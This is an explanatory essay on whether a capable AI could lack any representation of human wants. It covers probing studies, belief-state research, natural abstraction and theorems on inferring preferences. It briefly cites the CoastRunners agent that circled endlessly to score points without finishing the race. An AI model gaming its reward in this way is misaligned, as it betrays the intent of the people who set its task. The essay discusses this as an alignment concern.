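# Can a capable AI be trained without any representation of human wants and needs?

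## What would it mean for an AI to have no representation of human wants?

The most capable AI systems in wide use are language models, programs that learn to continue text by training on trillions of words, most of which people wrote. People write because they want things, as when they complain, haggle, give directions or review restaurants. A program that gets good at continuing such text must therefore, plausibly, represent what people want. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have reasons to ask whether a capable AI could lack such a representation.

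Their worry is older than language models. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who sets a machine to work, and cannot easily interrupt it, had better be sure its purpose is the one they "really desire". Iason Gabriel quotes the warning in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), along with two examples. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and got his wish. An AI agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled endlessly, scoring well but never finishing the race. Early alignment writers concluded that human values are too intricate to write down in full, and that a powerful machine working from an incomplete list could do terrible things with whatever the list left out. By 2020, John Wentworth could assume in *Alignment By Default* that his readers knew the essays "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes"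 and "Value is Fragile", which argue this. On this view, the machine starts without any knowledge of what people want, and somebody has to supply it.

Language models then learned from human text without anyone drawing up a list of human wants. If such models learn to represent those wants from the text, part of the old problem may look different. Some researchers would prefer to build systems with no model of people, so they need to know whether that is possible. Whether such systems would be safer is disputed.

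### How these systems learn

Training a language model starts with *pretraining*. Engineers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, and at each point in the text it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. For a text of n tokens, training lowers the quantity

−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)],

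which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that in fact came next. The formula has no term for people or for what they want. Anything about them has to come in through the text.

Most developers keep their training text private, but the Allen Institute for AI and its partners published theirs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76% came from web pages, nearly 14% from academic documents, about 7% from computer code, and the rest from mathematics, research papers and Wikipedia. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, is vaguer. It reports more than ten trillion tokens of text, from sources that include web crawls, licensed material, printed texts, the chats of users who allow it, and text that other AI models generated.

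Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text and has no particular disposition to be helpful. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant or an agent. During post-training, Olmo 3 first imitated worked examples of good answers, then learned from pairs in which one answer was better than the other, and then went through *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries something, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more reward. The reward can come from a program that checks a sum, or from a *reward model*, a second network that learns from people's comparisons to score outputs by how much people would prefer them.

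Human preferences enter openly during post-training. Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions crowd workers whose jobs include "preference selection". But post-training uses relatively little data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives a figure of 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3, less than 1% of the data used to train the base model. Keeping human wants out of a model would therefore involve far more than excluding the preference data.

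In *self-play*, by contrast, the system generates its own opponents, tasks or data. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned chess by playing against itself. Such a player improves because its opponent is a copy that improves too.

### Wants, needs and values

A person can need something without wanting it. For example, a man with high blood pressure feels well, and he leaves the drug his doctor prescribed in a drawer because it makes him dizzy, even though it would make a stroke much less likely.

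A *want*, or *preference*, is anything a person prefers, desires or aims at, whether or not they say so. People's wants show in their behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire describes a person with a desire as someone who tends to act, feel and think in certain ways. In its example, if Nora desires tea, she will typically make some, or feel the urge to if she can't yet. Likewise, the pills in the drawer are evidence of what the man wants, even if he tells his doctor that all is well.

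A *need* is what a person requires to live or do well. This is narrower than the everyday word, which also covers an arsonist's need for a match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes David Wiggins's account of this narrower sense, in which needs are things a person must have to avoid harm, whatever else they want. *Knowledge of Need* (McLeod, 2011) argues that people do not feel their own needs. They feel symptoms such as thirst or shortness of breath and infer the need from them, much as a doctor infers an illness. This inference can fail, since a medicine may cause thirst in someone who has no need to drink. A person can also have a need without feeling any symptom, as with high blood pressure.

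An AI could represent human needs without representing wants, or wants without needs. A program that reads blood-pressure charts may represent a patient's need for a drug but not his reluctance to take it. A program that predicts which prescriptions go uncollected might represent the reluctance but not the need.

The line between wants and needs is not perfectly clear. People once thought of refrigerators and internet access as wants, and many now call them needs. This leads some philosophers to suspect that a need is only a desire that society has come to expect will be met. The suspicion is weak for insulin and water but stronger for broadband.

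*Values* are the deeper things the man cares about, such as staying independent and seeing his granddaughter grow up. In the usual contrast, as described in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), preferences depend on a person's current understanding of the options. If he learns of a second drug that causes no dizziness, his preference may change while his values stay the same. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about values but a poor substitute for them.

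Gabriel makes a finer distinction between what a person's behaviour reveals, what the person would prefer if rational and informed, and what is in the person's interest. This patient's behaviour reveals a preference for leaving the drug in the drawer. If he were rational and informed, he would very likely prefer to take it or ask for another, and taking it is in his interest. A system could model his behaviour very well and still have little information about the other two.

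### Four grades of representation

"Representation" is at least as hard to define. Suppose a host asks a language model to plan a dinner for six and pastes in a long email thread with the guests. One of them, Maya, has a peanut allergy. She never mentions it, but the emails show that she once asked which oil a restaurant fried in, turned down a satay, and offered to eat beforehand so as to be no trouble. She needs a meal without peanuts and wants nobody to make a fuss, but the host's request includes neither fact.

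The allergy is *implicit* in the model if someone could compute it from the model's internal state, however laboriously. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) identifies three notions of representation in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, and this is close to the loosest of them. Under that notion, an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Wentworth's extreme case, in *Alignment By Default*, is a simulation of every molecule in some group of humans. The simulation contains everything there is to know about their values, but nothing in it marks which part is the values. Implicit representation is easy to achieve, because a network that retains what the emails said also retains whatever anyone could work out from them.

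The allergy is *decodable* if a simple readout finds it. The usual readout is a *probe*. Researchers record the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, for thousands of dinner requests in which they know who has an allergy. They then fit

ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers fitted to the labelled cases, g is a fixed function that turns the result into a prediction, and ŷ is the predicted answer. If the probe does well on new requests, the information sits in the activations in an accessible form. If it does badly, the information may be absent, or the probe may be too simple to find it. Baker and colleagues' middle notion also asks that the information be useful for the system's goals. A probe cannot settle that, and "decodable" leaves it out.

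The allergy is *used* if the model's outputs depend on it. Decoding it does not establish this, as a toy network in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows. The network takes three whole numbers i, j and k and computes three internal values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. Its output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is i + j + k. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first value, but changing that value would not change the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that in real networks, such information may be left over from earlier processing.

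A model can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) concerns vision models that count objects in an image. In the middle layers, probes found little trace of the count in the parts of the network that represent the objects, yet replacing the activations there with those from another image changed the answer. In the final layer, probes recovered the count very well from those parts, but the same swap no longer affected the answer. So a representation can meet a higher grade without meeting a lower one, and a failed probe is only weak evidence that a model doesn't use some information.

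*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends testing whether a model uses information by removing or changing it and seeing whether later computation changes as expected. For example, if erasing the information about Maya's allergy from the model's activations brings satay back to her menu, the model was using that information.

The last grade that Baker and colleagues describe is use, but a fourth matters for alignment. The allergy is *pursued* if the system acts to satisfy the need it creates, and a want is pursued if the system acts to satisfy it. Suppose the model predicts that Maya will leave the peanut brittle and tells the host to buy five portions instead of six. The allergy has changed the output, but the model hasn't acted to meet Maya's need. A system that pursued her need would find another dessert, and if the host had already bought the brittle,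 it would look for another way to keep her safe. Similarly, a burglar knows that householders want to keep their silver but doesn't act to satisfy that want.

A system can also produce good outcomes without pursuing them. A caterer's program with a fixed rule against nuts would protect Maya without containing any information about her.

The claim that an AI has "no representation of human wants" could thus mean any of four things. The strongest is that human wants are not even implicit in the AI. The weakest is that the AI does not pursue them, though it may still know a great deal about them.

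### "Capable", and "without human data"

A program can be *superhuman in one formal domain*, such as chess or theorem proving, where fixed rules define success. It can be *general at abstract reasoning*, able to solve unfamiliar puzzles and patterns. Or it can *work in the human world*, doing tasks such as drafting a contract, running an office or planning a dinner. Developers already test for these separately. Anthropic's report, for example, has one heading for ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, and another for "real-world professional tasks", which covers legal and office work.

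Whether a chess position is won doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it, but whether a city's transit system is good depends on the people who ride it. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant use the transit example in *Thoughts on Human Models*, and find it hard to see how one could even specify the task of designing a good system without modelling humans. They use *human model* to mean any part of a system that models how people think, choose or approve, whether or not its purpose is to capture what people want.

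The phrase "without human data" needs the same treatment. A program that starts from random numbers and learns a board game by self-play alone is usually called *tabula rasa*, because it has seen no human examples. But people chose the task, wrote the rules into the simulator, and set the reward at one for a win and minus one for a loss. They also decided how large the network is, how long it trains, and which failed versions to throw away. Any of these choices can carry information about human purposes, though for a board game it may be very little. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even puzzles contain information about whoever designed them.

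Labels such as "RL-Zero" and "synthetic" can obscure how much a model has learned from human writing. Ettinger and colleagues' Olmo 3 RL-Zero skips the imitation and preference steps and goes straight to reinforcement learning, but it starts from a base model pretrained on trillions of tokens of web pages and papers. Synthetic text is written by models, but those models have usually learned from people, and whatever they absorbed may pass into the text they produce.

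The most extreme case would be an AI trained in a program-generated virtual world that contains no human text or video. Kumar and Garrabrant think such a system would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Someone would still have to decide what the virtual world contains and what the AI is rewarded for.

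## Does learning to predict human text force a model to track what people want?

During pretraining, a model learns to track human wants only where doing so improves its predictions. Tracking them should often help, because what people want affects what they write. But training does not guarantee it, because some wants affect text too little for learning them to improve predictions much, and word associations can sometimes predict the text as well as a representation of the want would.

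### Wants as hidden causes of text

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, connects text to wants through the belief-desire-intention model, a picture of action that comes from philosophy. Suppose a customer receives a broken kettle. She wants her money back and believes the shop will pay if she sounds firm, so she forms the intention to write a firm letter, and she writes it. In symbols,

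(B, D) ∼ p(beliefs, desires),  I ∼ p(intention | B, D),  U ∼ p(text | I),

where B stands for the author's beliefs, D for her desires, I for her intention, U for the text, and ∼ means "comes at random from". A training corpus contains only the U's. The desire is a *latent variable*, a hidden cause of the data that nobody observes directly.

A model can predict text better by inferring what its author wants. If the opening lines of a message suggest that the customer wants a refund rather than another kettle, the word "refund" becomes more likely in the last paragraph and "replacement" less likely. Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that their predictions then depend on these representations. Such a model would use the author's wants to predict text without trying to fulfil them. Jiang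 (2023) similarly argues in *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that because people use language to convey meanings, and most sentences fit few meanings, a model that has learned which sentences are likely has also learned a lot about what they mean.

Andreas tested the idea on a made-up encyclopedia with three kinds of author. The first kind believed one set of statements, the second believed another, and the third believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article was a list of ten statements by a single author. A small network learned to predict 10,000 such articles without author labels. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the kind of author in 98% of new articles. When Andreas started the network from its average state for the first kind of author, 89% of what it generated fitted that author's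 beliefs.

These authors have beliefs but no desires, and Andreas presents weaker evidence about desires. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. One neuron separated favourable from unfavourable reviews with 92% accuracy, and fixing its value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote, so the neuron tracks an intention, though a shallow one. In another experiment, a prompt that described a careful professor who wanted to answer truthfully raised the share of true answers from about 38% to 58%. But that prompt stated the goal outright, so the result provides little evidence about whether models infer goals that authors leave unstated.

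### What a want is worth in bits

A model gains more by tracking a want when the want has more effect on the wording. Suppose an author is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and names the wanted drink 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, the café has run out or the author is ordering for a friend. A model that ignores the want can do no better than assign each drink a probability of 50%, so its training loss on that word is 1 bit.

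Now suppose that earlier in the text the author mentions a teapot or a coffee grinder, and that this hint points to the wanted drink 80% of the time. After a teapot, the probability that the author names tea is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,

and the average loss on the word is

−0.74 log₂ 0.74 − 0.26 log₂ 0.26 ≈ 0.83 bits.

A predictor given the author's actual want would assign 90% probability to the matching drink, for an average loss of 0.47 bits. But a language model receives only text, so it can reach that loss only when the earlier text establishes what the author wants.

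Averaged over all tokens, these savings would be too small to notice in the training loss. If one token in 10,000 is a choice of this kind, the hint saves about 0.000017 bits per token, and knowing the want for certain would save about 0.00005.

A model can still learn from such a small reduction in loss. Training adjusts the network in response to its errors on particular tokens, and the hint removes about a sixth of the loss on the token that names the drink. Training corpora are also enormous. Olmo 3's training mix has 5.93 trillion tokens. If one token in 10,000 were a choice of drink, the mix would contain 593 million such choices, and the hint would reduce the total loss by about 100 million bits. What the model learns also carries over to other words and other wants. Someone who wants tea is likely to ask for milk and complain about lukewarm water, and the general pattern that people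 ask for what they want applies to refunds and jobs as well as drinks.

### Belief states

Most texts contain more than one hint. In the tea example, each hint multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or four. Two hints towards tea give odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. A running probability distribution of this kind, over the possible values of a latent variable, is a *belief state*. If the variable has only two values, an ideal predictor can keep track of a single number, the logarithm of the odds, and add to it or subtract from it as evidence comes in. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports that small transformers do this for simple hidden causes. (Transformers are the type of neural network behind most current language models.)

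Wants also change. The author drinks the tea and then wants to go home, so a predictor has to allow for the hidden variable moving as well as for new evidence about it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, worked out what this implies for the inside of a network. They generated data with hidden Markov models, simple machines that at each step emit a token and move from one hidden state to another with fixed probabilities. Let η be the predictor's current list of probabilities for the hidden states. After it sees token x, Bayes' rule gives the new list

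η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table with the probability, for each pair of states, of moving from one to the other while emitting x. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

One of their machines had three hidden states. A belief about which state the machine is in consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For this machine, the beliefs that an ideal predictor could reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on the machine's output and fitted a linear readout from the transformer's final activations to the ideal belief states, and the readout reproduced the fractal. As a check, they shuffled which belief state went with which sequence, and the readout then put every point near the middle of the triangle.

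A second machine emits two random bits and then a third bit that depends on whether the first two match. Many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token and differ only in their predictions for later ones. The transformer still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but not distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). Wants are similar in that they often don't affect the next word but can affect later ones. The customer's wish for a refund doesn't affect the words "Dear Sir or Madam", but a network that discarded the evidence of that wish while predicting them would predict the third paragraph less accurately.

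Much human text also involves several people who want different things, as in a novel or a negotiation. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the joint output of two simple automata that reacted to each other. Separate parts of the activations tracked the state of each automaton almost perfectly. When the researchers inserted a different belief about one automaton, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to those the new belief implied. Tracking the two separately takes fewer dimensions than tracking every combination of their states. But the researchers also prove that any joint sequence can be described as the output of two interacting agents. So a network could contain two such "agents" even if nothing that produced the data had wants or would normally be called an agent.

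### A hidden variable in ordinary-looking text

These experiments all used artificial languages in which hidden states determine everything. In real text, a want is only one of thousands of influences, including grammar, topic and style. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) came closer to those conditions.

The text came from a "teacher", Google's base model Gemma-2-2B. Jerpelea used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of separate features, to choose eight unrelated directions in the teacher's activations. While the teacher generated text, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of the eight directions at every token. The hidden variable was which direction was active. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to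 one of its two neighbours, so each direction stayed active for about 20 tokens on average. The output still looked like somewhat rambling web text.

Jerpelea produced 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each, about 102 million tokens in total, and trained a "student" transformer with 110 million parameters from scratch on their text alone. For comparison, Jerpelea calculated the beliefs of an optimal observer that had access to the teacher and the rules of the ring and applied Bayes' rule at every token.

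A linear probe on the student's activations recovered the optimal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. The probe's best guess at the hidden state was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the optimal observer and 12.5% for blind guessing among the eight states. So the student had learned a good part of what could be known about the hidden state, even though the labels never included it.

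Two other students served as controls. The first learned from text that the teacher wrote without any pushing. The probe could not recover the beliefs from this student's activations, although its accuracy on the state was still above chance, probably because the eight features also appear in ordinary text. The low score makes it unlikely that the main result comes from the probe alone or from general knowledge of English.

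The second control was trained on text with the same eight directions, but with a variable that jumped to any of the other seven states with equal probability. On the original documents, it scored an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of about 52%. Most of the main student's success therefore came from detecting which feature was active in the recent text. The remaining 0.08 of R² seems to come from having learned how the variable moves. The two students did equally well on the part of each document before the first switch, where having learned this doesn't help.

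However, the main student had learned something about the ring. Jerpelea averaged the student's activations for each of the eight states, using only text from before the first switch, and looked for a plane in which the averages formed a circle. The true order of the states fit better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. For both controls, the true order fit no better than a typical one.

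Jerpelea did not alter the beliefs inside the student to see whether its predictions changed, so the variable can be decoded from the student, but the student may not use it. The variable was also easier to find than most wants would be, because each token carried about 0.05 to 0.1 nats (0.07 to 0.14 bits) of evidence about it. If choices of drink make up one token in 10,000, they give an average of about 0.00005 bits per token about who wants what, which is over a thousand times less. But Olmo 3's corpus is nearly 60,000 times larger than Jerpelea's, so in total it would hold more evidence about drinks than Jerpelea's held about the ring, although a model would also have far more other things to learn from it.

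### Off-the-shelf models and natural text

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six existing open language models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, strings of 20,000 letters ("F Q V F Q ...") generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The researchers designed 30 of the 40 for the study, so the language models were unlikely to have encountered those in training. Without retraining, the language models had to infer from each string what kind of hidden Markov model was producing it and which state it was in.

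Once the predictions had settled, linear probes recovered the belief states with R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. Inserting a different belief state into the activations shifted the predictions towards what that belief implied, while inserting a random one did not. This suggests that these models use the belief states to make their predictions.

A simpler explanation is that the models use only the last few letters. For typical machines, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as accurately as a rule that uses the last three to five letters. To test this explanation, Balcells and colleagues ran the same probes on strings with no structure beyond neighbouring letters. For most machines, the probes did better on the real strings, but they also did surprisingly well on the simplified ones, so part of the high R² doesn't come from tracking a hidden state. The researchers had also chosen machines that the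 models could predict well.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found something similar with numbers. They gave a small Llama model random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and after about a hundred of them its predictions matched the curve. When the average jumped from 300 to 700, the model's predicted average soon followed. Its predicted spread widened at first and took about 300 tokens to settle, much as one would expect if the jump had created uncertainty about which curve the numbers came from.

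These results suggest that training on text gives models a general ability to infer hidden causes, but they don't show which hidden causes a model tracks in ordinary text. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such causes in one layer of Gemma-2-9B. The possible beliefs over three alternatives form a triangle, and those over four form a pyramid, so Levinson searched for groups of features with these shapes and found 13 candidates. In five of them, a point's position within the shape predicted upcoming tokens better than any single feature did. None of three random control groups passed that test. Only one of the five also had a clear effect on what the model wrote when Levinson pushed the activations towards a corner.

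That group seems to track grammatical person (whether a passage is in the first, second or third person). Most of the others appear to concern sentence structure or formality, and none concerns wants. This fits the calculation in the tea example, since grammar affects nearly every token and a given want affects few. But Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and the search covered only one layer and one kind of shape, so it could easily have missed representations of wants.

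Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, studied emotions, which are closer to wants. They gave a language model stories one sentence at a time and asked it after each sentence to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was, from 0 to 10. In one story, the happiness rating falls when the hero tumbles into a hole and recovers when he rescues the creatures trapped there. Linear probes could predict the ratings from the model's activations on the story, before it was asked about emotions. Pushing the activations in the direction for happiness changed the ratings. The experiment didn't measure whether the model also tracked what the hero wants, though a reader usually has to do so to follow such a story.

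### From pressure to guarantee

Proving that a model must represent the causes of its text takes strong assumptions. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, suppose that hidden concepts generate the text, and that a model has enough data, enough capacity and successful training. They then show that, under some further technical conditions, its internal representation of a text x is approximately

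f(x) ≈ A [log p(c | x)] + b,

where the bracket lists the log-probability of every possible combination of concepts c given the text, and A and b are fixed numbers. In other words, the representation is a linear function of a belief state.

The approximation is good only if the text nearly determines the concepts. The same paper points out that a speaker's intent may not show in a sentence. The theorem therefore guarantees little about wants that people usually hide or needs they don't know they have. It also assumes a model with spare capacity.

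The limits of real models can have sharp effects. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and trained models of various sizes on the mixture. When biographies made up 30% or less of the data, a model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of them. At 40%, it learned about four fifths. Below the threshold, longer training barely helped. A smaller model trained on a mixture with 20% biographies learned almost none of them, even after about 3,000 exposures to each.

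Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. Capacity goes to whatever lowers the loss most, and material that lowers it too little gets none. The threshold for getting any capacity falls as models grow, so a large model could represent many wants that a small one has no room for, though perhaps not those that rarely appear in text. The biographies may exaggerate the problem, because each is a set of arbitrary facts, whereas learning one pattern in how people ask for things helps predict millions of sentences. But Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds for calculating the slope of a line, which is also a reusable skill.

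When a want affects the wording, a model can sometimes predict the effect without representing the want. In the tea example, a rule that gives "tea" a 74% probability after "teapot" has the same loss, 0.83 bits, as a model that infers what the author wants.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much information such associations carry. Static word embeddings give each word one fixed list of numbers, based on the words it tends to appear with. Barenholtz represented a text by the average of its words' lists, ignoring their order. For stories that conveyed one of twelve emotions without naming it, a simple readout from these averages ranked a story with a given emotion above a story with a different one 84% to 88% of the time. So a probe that can read an emotion off a model's activations may be detecting only vocabulary. Barenholtz did not test interventions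 like the one in which Bigelow and colleagues pushed a model towards happiness, and those remain better evidence than probes.

Associations between words also have structure. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces some of the geometry inside language models to how often pairs of words occur together. But that geometry survives large changes to the word counts, and the paper explains this with a latent variable that affects many words at once. If a model adds up the weights of ten hints that an author wants tea and uses the total to predict twenty later words, the total works much like a belief about what the author wants.

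Fixed associations between words fail when what someone talks about differs from what they want. Averaging each word's associations can't distinguish "I want tea, not coffee" from "I want coffee, not tea", because the words are the same. Someone who complains at length about tea uses the vocabulary of a tea drinker but will probably order coffee. Text is full of such cases, and a model that gets them wrong has a higher loss. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) found a matching pattern in models that learned to connect words with descriptions of a scene. Early in training, their progress followed how often the two occurred together, but later improvements did not.

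A model that has learned more than word associations may still track a different variable from the one a person would choose. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) trained a transformer on the paths of planets. It predicted orbits very well, but when the researchers trained it further to output the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and the law was different for each sample of solar systems.

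*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) then showed that training on the same orbits can produce two different internal models. A transformer that could see only the last two positions represented the gravitational force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). One that could see a hundred positions represented the shape of the ellipse instead. It made more accurate long-range predictions than the first, even though it represented the force that causes the orbits less precisely (R² of about 0.9).

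A model can predict a habit without representing the want behind it, much as it can predict a planet's elliptical orbit without representing the force that produces it. If a regular customer has ordered tea every morning for a year, a model can predict the next order just by continuing the pattern. A model that represents the customer's desire for tea will make different predictions once something changes, for example when the café runs out of tea or the customer's doctor forbids caffeine. Human writing contains many more such disruptions than a table of orbits does, so training on it probably does more to push a model to represent wants as well as habits. Even so, more than one set of wants can usually explain what a person does.

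## Would the wants be in the model as something that can be picked out?

Suppose an engineer has the molecule-by-molecule simulation from *Alignment By Default* and asks what a smoker in it wants. The simulation can predict that he will buy a pack of cigarettes at six tomorrow and tell his sister at nine that he wants to quit, but none of its variables stands for a want. The engineer would have to specify which arrangements of molecules count as wants, and what each is a want for. Wentworth calls this specification the *embedding* of human values in the model. He argues that any good enough predictor of people will have their values in it somewhere, so the hard part is finding the embedding.

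The simulation represents the smoker's wants only implicitly, but in a trained network they might be decodable.

### Why a limited predictor might keep track of wants

A molecular simulation of a forest predicts the forest perfectly without a variable for trees. Yet researchers have found neural networks, trained only to predict, in which "tree" corresponds to a single neuron or to one direction in the activations of a few neurons. Predictive accuracy therefore can't fully explain why these networks represent trees this way.

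Wentworth's explanation is that networks have limited memory. The simulation passes more information from each moment to the next than a network can, so the network has to keep summaries, and some summaries are much more useful than others. For someone across a field from a tree, the tree's height and species matter, but the exact position of a molecule in its trunk doesn't, because the jostling of the air in between wipes out the effects of that position. A *natural abstraction* is a summary that keeps everything about a thing that matters far away, and that stays much the same for any faraway place. If such summaries exist, many different systems with limited memory should arrive at the same ones, and people should already have done so.

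Wentworth thinks "human" is a natural abstraction, as "tree" is, and that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. Human values are a jumble of heuristics that happened to help our ancestors reproduce, but he points out that a tree is also a jumble on the inside, and "tree" is still a useful concept. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, would end up with a simple embedding of human values. Most of his stated doubts were about whether the idea extends from things to their properties, and whether natural abstraction is the right way to think about the subject at all. He also warned that researchers might not recognise the embedding if they saw it, because they don't know what kind of mathematical object a person's values are. *The Plan* (2025), his latest yearly research plan, still aims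 to search an AI's internal concepts for a suitable target, but only after better theory has made the search reliable.

Wentworth has since narrowed the claim. He is confident that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions, meaning that people care about trees, cars and other people, not quantum fields or random sets of atoms. He is much less sure about the values themselves, because they vary more between cultures than the idea of a tree does. He has said that his 70% was meant for the inputs and that he would now raise it to at least 85%, although the original post gives 70% for values. If the narrower claim is right, a network that predicts the smoker probably has concepts of cigarettes, lungs and sisters, but it may not have a distinct representation of how much he cares about each.

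Variation between cultures seems a weaker objection for a system that predicts text. Height also varies between people, and it is still a good variable. If everyone wanted the same things, tracking who wants what would do little to improve the system's predictions. The objection is stronger if cultures also disagree about what counts as wanting something.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, is more doubtful. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, traces most of their disagreement to natural abstraction, and gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being right about it. Yudkowsky replied that he expects an AI to share some concepts with people, such as "electron", but not concepts whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. One such concept is "easy to understand", which depends on who is trying to understand. An AI with nothing like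 effort might not have it. Yudkowsky thinks human values are "heavily reflective" in this way.

Wentworth thinks an AI may well have a concept of what is easy for a human to understand, since this helps it predict humans, but that it would use the concept very differently from a person. That would be enough for the wants to be in the model, since a system can keep track of a smoker's cravings without having any. Another participant in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* argues more directly that an efficient predictor should store people's values as fairly explicit variables, because people behave enough like agents with goals that treating them as such saves a lot of computation. It should also store what people say they value, even where their behaviour suggests otherwise, because how people see themselves affects what they do. For example, a smoker who thinks he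 is about to quit may buy his cigarettes one pack at a time.

The same discussion raises two objections that are harder to answer. First, a system that predicts much more accurately than people do may need different concepts from theirs. It could still model human concepts to predict what people will say, but "what he wants" would then belong to its model of how people talk, and its best predictions of what the smoker does would come from other parts of the system. Second, a thermostat might "want" 20 degrees for its sensor, for the room or for the whole world, and its behaviour fits all three. If people are like thermostats in this respect, a network has no single fact to discover about what the smoker wants.

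### Many wants fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) expressed this kind of worry mathematically in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were studying *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine is meant to infer from someone's actions what reward they are pursuing.

They describe a person with three functions. The *policy* π gives the action that the person takes in each situation. The *reward function* R stands for what the person wants, and gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, impatience and forgetfulness. A planner and a reward function fit the person if

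p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows all of π, which in the smoker's case includes what he would do if the shop closed, the price doubled, or a doctor showed him an X-ray of his lungs. Disruptions like these can distinguish a desire from a habit, but every pair that fits π predicts the same response to each one, so watching the smoker for longer can't help to choose between the pairs.

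Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof is to choose the planner that outputs π whatever R is. So if we know nothing about how a person plans, their behaviour can't rule out any set of wants.

This kind of result is called a *no-free-lunch theorem*, and it is bad news for anyone who wants to help. Let σ be the helper's policy, and let Reg(σ, R) be the regret, which is how much less reward σ earns than the best policy for R. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which gives

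max Reg(σ, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(σ′, R),

where the maximum on the left is over all reward functions R, and the one on the right is over all reward functions and all policies σ′. Suppose the helper can either hide the smoker's cigarettes or hand them over. One of these is worth 1 to him and the other −1, and the helper has no idea which is which. The worst mistake costs 2. Tossing a coin costs 1 on average, and no other method guarantees a smaller expected loss.

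Most people would say the smoker wants to be healthy and his planner gives too much weight to the next ten minutes. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other pairs of wants and planner, which they call degenerate, that fit any policy equally well.

In the pair (p_π, 0), the smoker wants nothing, because the reward is zero whatever he does. The "indifferent" planner p_π outputs his policy π for any reward function, so he still buys cigarettes at six and talks about quitting at nine.

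In the pair (p_g, R_π), the smoker wants to do exactly what he does. The reward R_π(s, a) is 1 if a is the action he takes in situation s, and 0 otherwise. The "greedy" planner p_g picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward. So he wants to buy cigarettes at six and to say the words "I want to quit" at nine, and he does both. On this account he is perfectly rational and has no wish to quit.

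In the pair (−p_g, −R_π), the smoker hates everything he does, including both smoking and talking about quitting. The action he takes always has a reward of −1, every alternative has a reward of 0, and the planner always picks the action with the lowest reward.

### Why preferring the simplest account does not help

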